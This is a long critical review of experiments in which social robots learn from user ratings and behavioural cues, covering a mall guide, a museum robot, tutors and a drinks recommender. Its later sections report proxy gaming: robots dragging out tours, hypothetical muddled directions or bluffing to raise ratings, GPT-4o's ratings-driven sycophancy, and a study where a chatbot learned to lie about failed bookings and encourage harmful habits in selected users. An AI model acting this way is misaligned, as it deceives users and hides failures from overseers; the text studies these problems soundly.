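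Another problem is that the models test many coefficients at once. The three models have 114 coefficients between them, not counting the intercepts, and ten are significant at the 5% level. For 28 of the others, the standard error is in the hundreds or thousands, which means the data were too thin to estimate them. Chance alone would be expected to produce about four significant results among the remaining 86. Some of the ten are therefore probably real, but none remains significant after a standard correction for testing so many coefficients.

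The two strongest results are for conversations with bystanders present, where detailed answers at normal speed and concise answers at high speed were both less likely to lead to a second turn. Both p-values are between 0.005 and 0.01, so the results are worth testing again.

It is also unclear which encounters went into the models. The degrees of freedom imply 870 encounters for ratings, 450 for closing and 892 for turns, but no single run had more than 480. The closing model seems to use the random encounters, because its null deviance, which depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, matches the 166 closings in that sample. The model also gives an ordinary estimate for fast, detailed speech, which would be impossible with data from a run where that arm never succeeded. The advice about closing therefore seems to come from holiday customers rather than the customers the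 robot learned from.

The models for ratings and turns include so many encounters that Song and colleagues probably combined each learning run with most of the random encounters, but they don't say so. If they did, the results mix weekdays and holidays without adjusting for the difference. Fast speech would then look better partly because the robot used it more often on holidays.

### Where the rewards agree and disagree

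The learning runs can't show that the choice of reward changed what the robot learned, because the floor, the day or luck with the first few customers could also have changed it. Some of the results are still reliable.

The most reliable finding is that customers rated slow speech lower than normal speech. Slow speech received a high rating 45% of the time in the rating run, compared with 62% for normal speech. In the random encounters, the figures were 41% and 60%. The gap was nearly the same in both samples, which came from different crowds, so an operator who cares most about ratings could reasonably drop the slow setting.

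In the holiday crowd, all three rewards also favoured fast speech over normal speech. Part of this agreement comes from how the researchers defined success. A customer who thanks the robot for its answer usually meets the criteria for both closing and turns at once. Ratings may overlap with the other two as well. Song and colleagues don't say what happened when a customer refused to give a rating, but their definition counts anything other than a 6 or 7 as a failure. If refusals counted as failures, the rating reward partly measured who was willing to stay.

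The rewards did seem to differ on detail. In the random encounters, detailed answers led to a second turn 64% of the time and concise ones 52%, but high ratings were slightly less common with detailed answers (56%) than with concise ones (60%). If ratings and turns were unrelated, a difference this large between the two rewards would happen by chance about 2% of the time. This is one of several comparisons that could be made from the table, so it is only suggestive. The result does make sense, since a longer answer gives people more to ask about, whether or not they wanted one.

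How much that disagreement matters depends on which other arms the robot can choose. With all six available, a robot that learned perfectly from conversation turns in the holiday crowd would have chosen fast, detailed speech. It would have earned a high rating 71.6% of the time, only two percentage points less than the best arm for ratings.

If the mall had ruled out both fast and slow speech, it would have had to choose between concise and detailed answers at normal speed. Detailed answers did better by at least 17 points on both closing and turns, while concise answers did better by six points on ratings. With fewer than 80 encounters per arm, the gap in ratings could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a robot that learned from either closing or turns would have given customers longer answers than they wanted.

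## Do ratings, behavioural cues or both teach a robot better?

The mall robot learned from one kind of reward at a time, but a robot could use both. Behavioural cues would provide a reward when customers leave no rating, and ratings would help to catch cues the robot had misread. Three other experiments, none with walk-up customers, have compared the two kinds of reward on a single robot, and two of them also tried a combination.

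### Learning which songs and videos people like

In 2024, researchers in Madrid reported an experiment with Mini, a desktop robot that entertains older adults and gives them mental exercises. The participants were 24 students in their twenties who had never used Mini before. Over four weeks, each student came alone, at times they chose, for at least five sessions of 20 minutes. They spent an average of 167 minutes with the robot.

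Mini offered 15 activities, such as photos of animals, sports videos and Spanish rock. The researchers included sad photos and plain noise because they expected people to dislike them. Before the first session, each student rated all 15 activities from 0 to 5 in an online survey. Mini had no access to these answers, which the researchers later used to check what it had learned.

For each activity, Mini kept a value, *Q*, as its estimate of how much the student liked it. Every *Q* started at 5, so that each activity would get a chance. After an activity, Mini received a reward *r* between 0 and 5 and updated the value:

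new *Q* = *Q* + 0.5(*r* − *Q*)

This moves *Q* halfway towards the latest reward. A reward of 1 takes it from 5 to 3, and another takes it to 2. The latest reward has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The robot can therefore adapt when a student's tastes change, but one odd rating shifts *Q* a lot. Half the time, the student picked the next activity from a menu. Otherwise Mini proposed one, favouring activities that had a high *Q* or had been played little.

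The researchers split the students at random into three groups of eight, each with a different reward:

- **Ratings:** Mini asked for a score from 0 to 5 after every activity and used it as the reward.
- **Cues:** Mini never asked. The reward was 2 × (the student chose the activity) + 2 × (the student finished it) + 1 × (it lasted a typical time), where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. "Typical" meant within one standard deviation of the average for all users.
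- **Both:** Mini asked for a score half the time and averaged it with the cue reward. The rest of the time, it used the cue reward alone.

Choosing a song from a menu counts as implicit feedback here because the user, though acting deliberately, is requesting a song and not judging how the robot did.

### A flaw in the cue formula

The cue reward depends heavily on who picked the activity:

| What happened | The student chose it | Mini proposed it |
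|---|---|---|
| Finished, typical duration | 5 | 3 |
| Finished, unusual duration | 4 | 2 |
| Cancelled, typical duration | 3 | 1 |
| Cancelled, unusual duration | 2 | 0 |

An activity that Mini proposes can receive a reward of at most 3. A song that Mini picks receives 3 if the student listens to the end, whether it is a favourite that delights the student or a dull song the student politely sits through. The formula also gives 3 to a song that the student chose and then cancelled near the end.

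The formula also penalises Mini for proposing something the student likes. Suppose a favourite still has its starting value of 5. If Mini proposes it three times and the student enjoys it every time, *Q* falls to 4, then 3.5, then 3.25. *Q* can rise again only if the student chooses the favourite from the menu.

The duration term adds little. A photo slideshow always ran for 40 seconds, so anyone who finished one took the typical time. The term mostly repeats the credit already given for finishing.

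A better formula would treat the student's free choices separately from their responses to Mini's proposals. What the student freely chooses is informative, but when Mini makes the proposal, the only useful information is whether the student lets it run. A robot could compare that with how often people let other proposals run.

### Why did a weak signal help?

At the end, the researchers compared each *Q* with the student's earlier survey answer. They used the root mean squared error, which is zero for perfect agreement and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones. They also used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order matches the student's own and about 0 for guessing.

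The last two columns come from the data the researchers published for every student. The first of these columns shows what the error would have been if Mini had learned nothing and given every activity a 3.

| Reward | Error | Rank correlation | Error if every *Q* were 3 | Activities per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1.355 | 0.567 | 1.40 | 89 |
| Cues | 1.662 | 0.178 (not significant) | 1.43 | 104 |
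| Both | 0.772 | 0.811 | 1.30 | 143 |

Combining ratings and cues worked much better than using either alone. Cues alone produced larger errors than giving every activity a 3. Ratings alone produced only slightly smaller errors than that, but they did put the activities in a roughly sensible order.

It is puzzling that the combined reward produced the best result. Ratings alone ought to have had an advantage, because the same people filled in the survey using the same 0-to-5 scale, but they did only moderately well. Cues alone did worst, yet they made up three quarters of the combined reward on average, because Mini asked for a score only half the time and then gave it only half the weight.

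Averaging in a weaker signal can help, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the two signals' errors are unrelated, the squared error of a plain average is

(squared error of ratings + squared error of cues) / 4

Averaging ratings and cues gives a smaller squared error than ratings alone as long as the cues' squared error is less than three times that of the ratings. In the Mini experiment it was only 1.5 times as large, so averaging could have helped.

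But it could not have helped this much. Putting the two groups' errors into the formula gives an error of about 1.07 for a plain average and about 1.29 for the mixture Mini used, which put a quarter of the weight on ratings. Even the best possible weights would give 1.05, still well above 0.772. These figures are also optimistic, because they are based on the errors being unrelated. In fact, the final values in both groups were about 0.8 too high on average, and averaging can't remove a shared error.

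Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, even though the groups were small. Pairing each student in the combined group with each in the ratings group gives 64 pairs, and in 61 of them the student in the combined group had the smaller error. If the groups were equivalent, a result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand experiments.

The same check gives a different result for ratings and cues. The student in the ratings group had the smaller error in only 36 of 64 pairs, close to the 32 expected by chance. Errors in the cue group ranged widely, from 0.64 to 2.65. The student with the lowest error did better than anyone in the ratings group, and the one with the highest accounts for almost a third of the cue group's squared error. The difference between 1.355 and 1.662 is therefore very weak evidence about which signal is better. The rank correlations are stronger evidence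 in favour of ratings.

A likelier explanation for the combined group's success is that its students did more activities, 143 each compared with 89 in the ratings group. This gave Mini more chances to move away from its starting value of 5, which was far too high for most activities. The researchers found no significant differences in how often the groups played each kind of activity, but with eight students per group, their tests could detect only large differences.

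Noise is the clearest case. Students in the ratings group had given it an average of 1.25 in the survey, but they played it only three times each, and its average *Q* was still 3.4 at the end. Students in the combined group had given it an average of 1.1 and played it about eight times each, and its average *Q* ended at 1.4.

With the update rule as described, three plays should have been nearly enough, since three rewards of 1 take *Q* from 5 to 1.5. The published values suggest that Mini often learned more slowly. In 18 cases, only one play of an activity was recorded, and in 13 of these the final *Q* was 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 or 4.9. These are the values that a step of 0.1 gives for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a step of 0.5, even a reward of 4 would have lowered *Q* to 4.5.

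If the step really was 0.1 for some students, the number of plays matters a lot, because 59% of the starting value would remain after five plays, compared with 3% at a step of 0.5. The researchers had rejected 0.1 in a preliminary simulation because it was too slow, so the 0.1 may have been a mistake in the software or the write-up.

Extra plays probably don't fully explain the difference. One student in the combined group did 129 activities and had an error of 0.56, while one in the ratings group did 137 and had an error of 0.88. Ratings and cues may also complement each other. A student asked about Spanish rock may be rating only the song Mini has just played, which could be a bad example. Going back to the menu for more Spanish rock is evidence of how much the student likes the whole category, which is what the survey measured.

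To find out how much combining ratings and cues helped, the researchers could have collected both from every student and run all three update rules on the same record. Each rule would have learned from the same plays, although the record would still have depended on which reward Mini was using when it made its proposals.

Students who had to score every activity spent about as long with Mini as the others did, a mildly encouraging side result for anyone who wants to use ratings. But these students had volunteered for an experiment, and a shopper has less reason to put up with constant questions.

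### Words against faces in a robot waiter

The Mini experiment didn't use cameras to detect smiles, so we can't use it to compare facial expressions with what people say. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* compares the two in a robot learning how to approach a customer and where to stand. The researchers first showed people online a set of approaches, asked how appropriate each one was, and trained a starting policy on the answers. They then built two versions that kept learning from the customer, one from spoken responses and the other from facial expressions.

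The 21 participants each tried both of these, along with a version that kept to the starting policy and one that behaved at random. Because everyone tried every version, a generous person raised all four scores alike. The Mini experiment lacked this advantage, since one group could contain more generous people than another.

Participants found both learning versions more enjoyable and more sociable than the other two, and thought the robots positioned themselves more appropriately. So facial expressions taught the robot something useful, even though software can misread faces. But these are gains over robots that didn't learn from the customer, so they don't show whether facial expressions teach a robot better than words do.

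The ranking comes from questions about how well the robot adapted. Gunes and Churamani report that participants preferred the version that learned from speech and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they had said. The researchers take this as clear evidence that adapting to emotion alone is not enough in a task like waiting tables.

This result is weak support for that conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. Only one version learned from what participants said, so it would be expected to win on that question. The face-reading robot could have lost even if it had responded perfectly to every frown.

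The experiment was also short. According to the supplement to *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, each version had four tasks per participant. That left little time for trial and error, so the starting policy must have determined much of the robot's behaviour. A longer experiment might have favoured facial cues, since Gunes and Churamani point out that people give spoken feedback less often as time goes on, give more praise than criticism, and sometimes let mistakes pass.

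Nobody tested a robot waiter that combined the two signals, although the team recorded both in all four versions and ignored whichever one a version didn't need. These recordings could show how often customers who looked pleased also gave a pleased answer in the same encounter. If the two signals nearly always agree, adding facial expressions to answers gains little, but if they often disagree, the designer has to decide which to believe.

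Learning from either signal can also make a robot less likeable. Gunes and Churamani describe an experiment in which a robot tutor learned which supportive remarks led to progress and positive reactions, and settled on them. People solved logic puzzles more efficiently with a tutor that kept varying its remarks, and they liked it better. This matters most for a robot with regular customers, who would hear the same remarks repeatedly.

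### What a press of a button implies, and what an action implies

Mini gave a rating and a cue equal weight whenever it had both, without any evidence that they were equally reliable. A more principled method estimates how likely each rating or cue would be if the person had a given set of preferences, then looks for the preferences that best explain all the feedback. PIE (preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback), which Candon and her colleagues presented in 2026, takes this approach. Their work is also the most recent direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback.

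In Candon's pizza-making task, the robot fetches ingredients and the person puts them on the pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot doesn't know the person's preferences, such as whether the cheese should go on before the sauce or how many ingredients may sit on the table at once. She describes these preferences with eight numbers, or weights, six for the order of the ingredients and two for how crowded the table is.

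For either partner, the value of an action is

progress towards the pizza + γ × (**w** · **φ**)

Here **φ** lists how the action relates to each of the eight preferences, **w** lists their weights, and γ sets how much preferences count compared with getting the pizza made. The key assumption is that the robot and the person have different actions but share the same **w**. If the person puts the cheese on first, the robot can infer that it should fetch the cheese first, although it never puts anything on a pizza itself.

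The robot turns each piece of feedback into two sets of actions, accepted and rejected:

- If the person presses the "good" button, the accepted set contains what the robot just did, and the rejected set contains everything else it could have done.
- If the person presses the "bad" button, the sets swap places. Any of the alternatives might have been acceptable.
- When the person does something, the accepted set contains that action, and the rejected set contains everything else the person could have done at that point.

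The third rule applies at every step, whether or not the person wants to teach the robot. The robot infers nothing from the lack of a button press.

To compare possible weights, the robot calculates how probable the feedback would be under each. It assumes that people tend to choose better actions but sometimes slip. The probability of a piece of feedback is

sum of e^(β × value) over the accepted actions / sum of e^(β × value) over all the actions

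The number β measures how reliable the feedback is. At β = 0, people choose at random, so their feedback tells the robot nothing about which action is best. When β is large, they almost always pick the best action.

In an invented example, a robot can fetch cheese, sauce or olives, and it fetches cheese. These actions are worth 2, 1 and 0 under one set of weights, and 0, 1 and 2 under a second set. With β = 1, the probability of a "good" press is 67% under the first set and 9% under the second, so praise favours the first set by about 7.4 to 1. The probability of a "bad" press is 33% under the first set and 91% under the second, so criticism favours the second set by only 2.7 to 1. Praise is more informative because it picks out one action, while criticism only rules one out. If the robot thought the person was pressing almost at random, with β = 0.1, the same praise would favour the first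 set by only 1.2 to 1.

A fully Bayesian robot would update a probability for every possible set of weights, as the face-reading taxi did with its six assignments. But eight weights that can each take any value have too many possible combinations to list. PIE instead starts with random guesses. After each step, it adjusts every guess to make all the feedback so far more probable, then uses the average of the guesses. This is practical, but because every guess is adjusted to fit the same feedback, the guesses may end up close together, which would make the robot look surer than it should be.

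The method also requires the designer to know in advance which eight things people might care about. The robot judges each human action by its immediate value, so it would misread someone who did something awkward to make a later step easier. Candon says the approach would need changing for tasks where most of the reward comes at the end.

### Does the combination work on real people?

Candon first tested PIE on simulated people, with 100 different sets of preferences and ten pizzas each. She measured error as the distance between the estimated and true weights. The average error was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The improvement from combining them was statistically significant.

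These conditions were very favourable. The simulated people chose their actions by the same formula the robot used to interpret them. They also pressed a button at every step and never made a mistake. Real people press buttons far less often.

The combined robot also had twice as much feedback, with a press and an action at each step instead of only one. If error shrinks with the square root of the amount of feedback, as it does for simple averages, doubling the presses would have reduced the error from 0.25 to about 0.18, and doubling the actions from 0.24 to about 0.17. On that rough estimate, most of the improvement came from more feedback, and only a little from using two kinds.

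The robot's errors also depended on how reliable it assumed each signal to be. The worst result, an error of 0.44, came from a robot that learned only from button presses and assumed they were almost random, when in fact every press was correct. In a second simulation, errors rose significantly when the robot made wrong assumptions about how carefully people chose their own actions. The method therefore replaces Mini's arbitrary equal weights with an estimate of each signal's reliability, which the designer still has to get right.

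Candon then had 21 people, most of them students, make three pizzas each with a real robot arm. Shutter, the small robot from her photography study, sat on the table and occasionally reminded them to give feedback. Each person chose a way of working from a list, and the experimenter checked that they understood it. They also made a practice pizza, which Candon used to estimate how reliable each person's presses and actions were. The robot didn't adapt during the session. Candon ran the learning method on the recordings afterwards, which let her test all three kinds of feedback on the same behaviour.

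| Feedback | Error in the weights | Share of the robot's actions that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

All the errors are much larger than in the simulation, partly because people made three pizzas instead of ten. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.07). Buttons alone were significantly worse than the average of the three, but Candon did not directly compare any two kinds. She calls the findings modest and says they should be interpreted cautiously.

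The right-hand column matters more to the person making the pizza, because it shows how often the robot would do the wrong thing if it acted on what it had learned. Actions alone did three percentage points better than the combination, but that gap is well within the margin of error, so adding button presses to actions made no detectable difference. Adding actions to button presses probably did help, because a robot that relied on buttons alone would have been wrong nearly half the time.

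A guide robot would find it hard to repeat this. Putting cheese on a pizza is part of the task the robot and the person share, so it directly shows how the person wants the task done. A shopper listening to directions does very little that is as informative. A mall robot also wouldn't have anything like the practice pizza. Candon knew which preference each person was following on it, so she could work out how far to trust that person before the learning began.

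### What counted as the right answer?

Researchers need a benchmark to judge whether one signal teaches better than another. All three teams chose a benchmark that resembled one of the signals.

| Experiment | The right answer | Signal closest to it | Which single signal did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | The student's earlier survey ratings | Ratings | Ratings, by rank correlation |
| Robot waiter | Answers to questions about the robot, including how well it adapted to what people said | Spoken responses | Spoken responses, on that question |
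| Candon's pizzas | The way of working that the person had agreed to follow | The person's own actions | Actions, though not conclusively |

In each experiment, the signal most similar to the measure of success did better. Mini's ratings predicted other ratings, and the robot waiter that learned from speech did best on a question about speech. Candon's participants had just agreed to work in a certain way, so their actions were almost bound to match it, while the buttons recorded only their opinions of the robot.

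If the Madrid researchers had instead measured which activities students chose to return to, the cue formula would have had the advantage, because it gives two points for that. The buttons might have done better if Candon had asked people afterwards how much they had enjoyed working with the robot.

The choice of measure also affects how impressive the successful combinations are. Mini's combined reward did best on a measure that should have favoured ratings, which makes its success more impressive than the same result on a neutral measure, even if extra plays account for part of it. PIE's combination had the smallest error in the weights, but it made no fewer mistakes than actions alone.

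A guide robot's customers want to find a shop, but ratings and cues from the conversation don't directly measure whether they get there. None of the three experiments had such an outcome to check its rewards against.

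## Can a robot raise its reward without serving people better?

A rating, a goodbye or a smile is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what a guide robot's customer wants. Proxies usually rise and fall with the quality of service. But a learning robot shifts towards any behaviour that raises the proxy, which can include behaviour that doesn't serve the customer better.

The mall study's reward for conversation turns would be easy to exploit because it only requires both sides to speak twice. Suppose the robot greets a customer, the customer asks for a shoe shop, and the robot gives such clear directions that the customer nods and walks off. This counts as a failure because the customer spoke only once. It would have counted as a success if the directions had been muddled and the customer had to ask again. A robot that can choose between clear and muddled directions could therefore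 learn to give muddled ones.

The robot would confuse people without intending to. Its update rule makes an action more likely when a higher reward follows it, whether the reward rose because customers were confused or because the directions were better. In the same way, a robot comes to prefer an option whose funny mistakes make people smile. An error like this in a survey gives the operator one wrong figure, but in a learning robot it also changes how the robot treats the next customer.

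### A museum guide that learned to keep visitors

From 2019, a wheeled robot called Lindsey gave tours of the archaeology gallery at The Collection, a free museum in Lincoln, England. Visitors picked one of four tours on its touchscreen, each with five or six exhibits, and could stop the tour or walk away at any time. In its first 103 days, Lindsey gave more than 2,300 tours, and visitors completed only about 18% of them.

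Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) tried to improve on this in *Learning on the Job* by rewarding the robot for engagement. Before December 2021, each tour followed a fixed order, and visitors decided at each exhibit whether to hear more. After that, the robot chose the order and decided whether to say more about each exhibit.

Software used the robot's head camera to score the visitors' engagement from 0 to 1 about once a second. A girl looking elsewhere got a low score, a man photographing the robot a medium one, and a man looking at its screen a high one. The robot averaged these scores over each action, such as driving to an exhibit or describing it, and classed the result as low, medium or high. The reward was then a random number from the matching third of the scale, so it averaged 0.17 for low engagement, 0.5 for medium and 0.83 for high.

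The robot learned with a method called upper confidence bound value iteration. It described each situation by the tour, the exhibits already visited, its last action and the visitors' engagement. Before each tour, it did the following:

1. Count how often each action in each situation had led to each possible next situation.
2. Use these counts to estimate how much reward each action would bring over the rest of the tour.
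3. Add a bonus for actions it had rarely tried in that situation.
4. Plan to take whichever action had the highest total.

The bonus was √(1/*N* + *k*/(20*N*)), where *N* is the number of times the robot had tried the action in that situation and *k* is the number of steps left. With ten steps left, it was 1.22 after one try and 0.12 after 100. Unlike Thompson sampling, which explores through random draws, this method explores by raising its value estimates most for the actions the robot has tried least. Because the counts included thousands of the old tours, the bonus for the familiar route was already small.

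Over eight weeks of learning, visitors saw an average of 22.8% more exhibits per tour, and the chance of completing a tour rose by about 30%. If the 30% increase is relative and the usual completion rate was still 18%, about 23% of tours were completed after the increase.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide then restored the old tours for two weeks, and both figures returned to their earlier levels. This is good evidence against a lasting change in the visitors, such as wanting to spend longer in museums after lockdown. It is weaker evidence against a temporary change, because the learning period included the Christmas holidays. The researchers plot the number of tours for each week but give no total for the learning period and no significance tests.

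Some of the increase may also have nothing to do with learning. The old robot kept asking visitors whether they wanted to hear more, which gave them a convenient moment to stop. The new one didn't ask. A comparison with a robot that chose its actions at random, also without asking, would have shown how much of the improvement came from what Lindsey had learned.

### Were the longer tours better tours?

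Del Duchetto and Hanheide wanted to know whether an engagement reward would lead to longer interactions, and it probably did. They didn't measure how satisfied visitors were or what visitors learned about archaeology. For the museum, longer tours are a stand-in for tours that people enjoy or learn from.

The researchers note that the reward was biased towards longer tours. It was always positive, so every extra action increased the total. In an invented example with one reward per exhibit, a tour of six exhibits at an engagement of 0.4 earns 2.4, while a tour of three at 0.7 earns 2.1. Lindsey's three-level scoring would turn these into averages of 3.0 and 2.5, so the less engaging tour would still earn more. A human guide might cut a tour short for a tired family. Lindsey could also end a tour, but its reward provided no incentive to do so.

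The extra descriptions are a similar case. Under the old system, a visitor who asked for an extra description wanted one. Once the robot decided when to give them, it lost this information and gained a way to collect another reward at the same exhibit. It learned to give extra descriptions most often near the start of a tour, and later only when engagement was medium or high. A considerate guide would do roughly the same, but this is also a good way to collect rewards from people who are unlikely to leave.

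During the learning period, visitors saw more exhibits but looked less interested. The camera detected less engagement on average than before the period or in the two weeks after it. Engagement was also steadier, staying at the same level from one action to the next almost half the time instead of about a third, but steady engagement can still be low.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made engagement harder to detect. That would explain the recovery in the last two weeks only if fewer visitors were wearing masks by then. Alternatively, the old tours may have lost bored visitors early, leaving mostly keen ones at the later exhibits. If the new tours kept some of the bored visitors, average engagement would fall even if nobody was more bored than before. A robot that had learned to drag out its tours could also produce the same figures.

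The best argument in Lindsey's favour is that its visitors could leave. Del Duchetto and Hanheide cite a five-year experiment with four museum robots, which found that long presentations without interaction drove people away. If visitors stay, that is some evidence that they find the tour tolerable, and seeing more of the gallery may be valuable in itself. Holding people's attention is harder to justify for a guide robot in a mall, because its customers are trying to get somewhere else.

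### Is a laugh the goal?

Smiles and laughter are a more suitable reward for a robot that is meant to be funny. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) tested such a reward with 24 students in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*. Each student had two sessions with Reeti, a small robot with a movable face. In each session, Reeti performed 25 actions, which were jokes, funny noises, grimaces and combinations of them. It chose actions at random in one session and learned which kinds worked best in the other. Half the students had the learning session first.

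The reward was the average of a smile score and a laughter score, both measured from the punchline to the end of the action. Across both sessions, the learning robot scored hardly higher than the random one. Weber and colleagues report no effect, although their printed p-value of 0.022 would normally count as significant. That value is probably a typing error, because the difference (0.0123) and standard error (0.0157) printed beside it give a one-sided p-value of about 0.22.

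In the first session, the 12 students with the learning robot smiled and laughed significantly more than the 12 with the random one (p = 0.02). They were still more amused than the other group in the second session, even though they now had the random robot. Weber and colleagues attribute this to a good first impression, but these 12 students could equally have been people who smile more easily, since they smiled more with both robots. The two groups had rated their own sense of humour about equally, but people who think they have a good sense of humour don't necessarily smile a lot.

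In the questionnaires, students sometimes found the random robot funnier. Weber and colleagues think this was because it varied its act more, while the learning robot kept returning to whatever had worked. Smiles were close to the goal of amusing the audience, but the robot was rewarded for one joke at a time, so the reward didn't capture how people felt about the whole show. The students also disliked the robot's monotonous voice, which it couldn't improve by choosing different jokes.

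### Advice about juice

Ritschel, Seiderer and colleagues (2018), in *Drink-O-Mender*, rewarded a Reeti robot for what people drank. At a public science night in Augsburg, Germany, the robot offered visitors five drinks and tried to steer them away from the ones with the most calories. It had two arms. One warned people that grape juice had a lot of calories, and the other pointed out that tomato juice and iced tea had the fewest. After a visitor had poured a drink, a scale weighed the cup, and the reward was

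1 − (calorie content of the drink / calorie content of grape juice) × (amount poured / size of the cup)

A full 100 ml cup of grape juice scores 0. A visitor who pours only 10 ml of juice scores 0.9, while one who fills the cup with a drink that has half the calories scores 0.5. An empty cup would score 1, the maximum. These scores suit the goal of reducing calories, but if the goal is to get thirsty people to choose a healthier drink, the robot could earn a high reward by discouraging them from drinking.

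After four hours and 78 recorded interactions, the robot favoured the warning about grape juice, but this doesn't show that it had learned to persuade people. Visitors chose grape juice 32 times, about twice as often as if they had picked from the five drinks at random. They chose apple or orange juice 25 times and tomato juice or iced tea 21 times. The warning may have put some people off grape juice, or it may have made the drink more appealing. There was no group without advice for comparison, so the robot found only that one message had a higher average reward than the other.

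Even that is doubtful, because the reward included readings from ten interactions in which the scale registered more than the cup could hold, for example when someone put the whole juice container on it. Ritschel and colleagues did not intend the event as a formal evaluation, and they conclude that the robot's arguments need to improve before anyone can tell whether the learning works.

This reward measured something close to the researchers' goal, since it was based on the drink and not on how people reacted to the robot. But it didn't measure what the visitors wanted, so someone who came for grape juice, got it and enjoyed it counted as a failure.

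### When attention is part of the service

If people visit a robot to be entertained, holding their attention is a large part of its job. A robot that teaches also has to hold attention, because a child who ignores it won't learn much, but a child can watch it closely without learning anything.

*Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots* (Ahmad, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured both attention and learning. Twenty-four children aged 10 to 12 played snakes and ladders with a Nao robot once a week for four weeks, and the robot taught them six words of an artificial language in each session. A bandit algorithm chose whether the robot's comments on the game were supportive, competitive or neutral. During the game, the robot received a reward of 0.25 for each of four things the child did: looking at it, looking happy, saying something, and waving or making a fist. In the vocabulary test afterwards,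 the reward was 1 if the child remembered the word and 0 otherwise.

The researchers fixed the dice so that every child won the first and third games and lost the others. The table shows the average time children spent on each behaviour during the game, measured from video, and their average score in the test straight afterwards.

| Session | Game | Looking at the robot | Smiling | Talking | Words remembered (out of 6) |
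|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Won | 172 s | 40 s | 14 s | 4.6 |
| 2 | Lost | 171 s | 30 s | 16 s | 5.6 |
| 3 | Won | 173 s | 53 s | 17 s | 5.7 |
| 4 | Lost | 258 s | 31 s | 20 s | 4.6 |

In the last session, when the robot had settled on neutral comments, children looked at it for one and a half times as long as before but remembered about one word fewer. The study can't show whether the robot had learned to attract attention in a way that made it teach less well, because the words were different each week and there was no control group. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the children looked more because they knew they were saying goodbye, and rushed the test because nobody would ask them about the words again.

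Children smiled more in both of the games they won, so part of the robot's reward depended on the dice, which its comments could not affect.

In an earlier study by the same group, the robot followed fixed rules and children looked at it for an average of only 48 seconds per game, compared with 194 seconds in the new study. Yet the children remembered about the same number of words per session, 5.2 in the earlier study and 5.1 in the new one. The schools, the robot's posture and the gap between sessions all differed, so this isn't a fair test of the learning algorithm. Still, beyond some point, extra attention may raise a teaching robot's reward without helping children learn more.

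### Ratings can be courted too

A robot can also raise its ratings without improving its service. A guide robot could learn to beg for a rating of 7, or to compliment customers just before showing them the tablet, if its designer had included those options. These tactics would work better on customers who are too polite to refuse. Smaller changes can also raise ratings, such as saying "we" instead of "I" or promising a dance for five stars.

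Bluffing is a more serious problem when customers rate the robot before trying its directions. A robot that admits it doesn't know where a shop is will disappoint them, so if it could guess confidently instead, it would probably learn to do that.

Studies of robots provide little evidence on this question, partly because the robots in them had few ways to win people's favour. There is more evidence from chatbots, which can write anything and which companies have trained on users' ratings.

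In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

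This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake. The company had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it didn't publish a comparison with a version without the thumbs reward. The account makes it plausible that ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up by pleasing people would naturally do well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much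 on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of behaviour to study it. They trained a small chatbot, mostly on ratings from users simulated by another language model. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

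In one task, the chatbot had to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but became more likely to talk users out of booking.

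Another task included users who wanted encouragement for harmful habits, such as drug use. In one version, only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for giving it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An operator who checked its average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users in these experiments. They set up these users so that bad behaviour would sometimes earn good ratings, and they call one of their four types of task unrealistic. The results show what a chatbot can learn if such users exist and it can identify them, but not how common such users are.

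### How much of this applies to six speech settings?

A bandit that chooses between six ways of speaking can't do most of these things. It can't invent a lie or a compliment, because it controls only the speed and the level of detail. It can't pick out gullible customers either, because it applies the same policy to everyone. The worst it can do is settle on the least suitable of the six settings its designers chose. In the mall's random encounters, the best setting earned a high rating 74% of the time and the worst 40%. Settling on the worst would therefore be a serious mistake, but an operator could undo it in a minute.

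A robot with few possible behaviours is also less likely to have one that raises its reward without helping anyone. If one in a hundred behaviours did this, a robot with six would have about a 6% chance of having at least one, while a system that could try a thousand would almost certainly have one. Lindsey was between these two. It could vary the order of the exhibits and adapt to its visitors, but by early 2022 it had tried only about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action.

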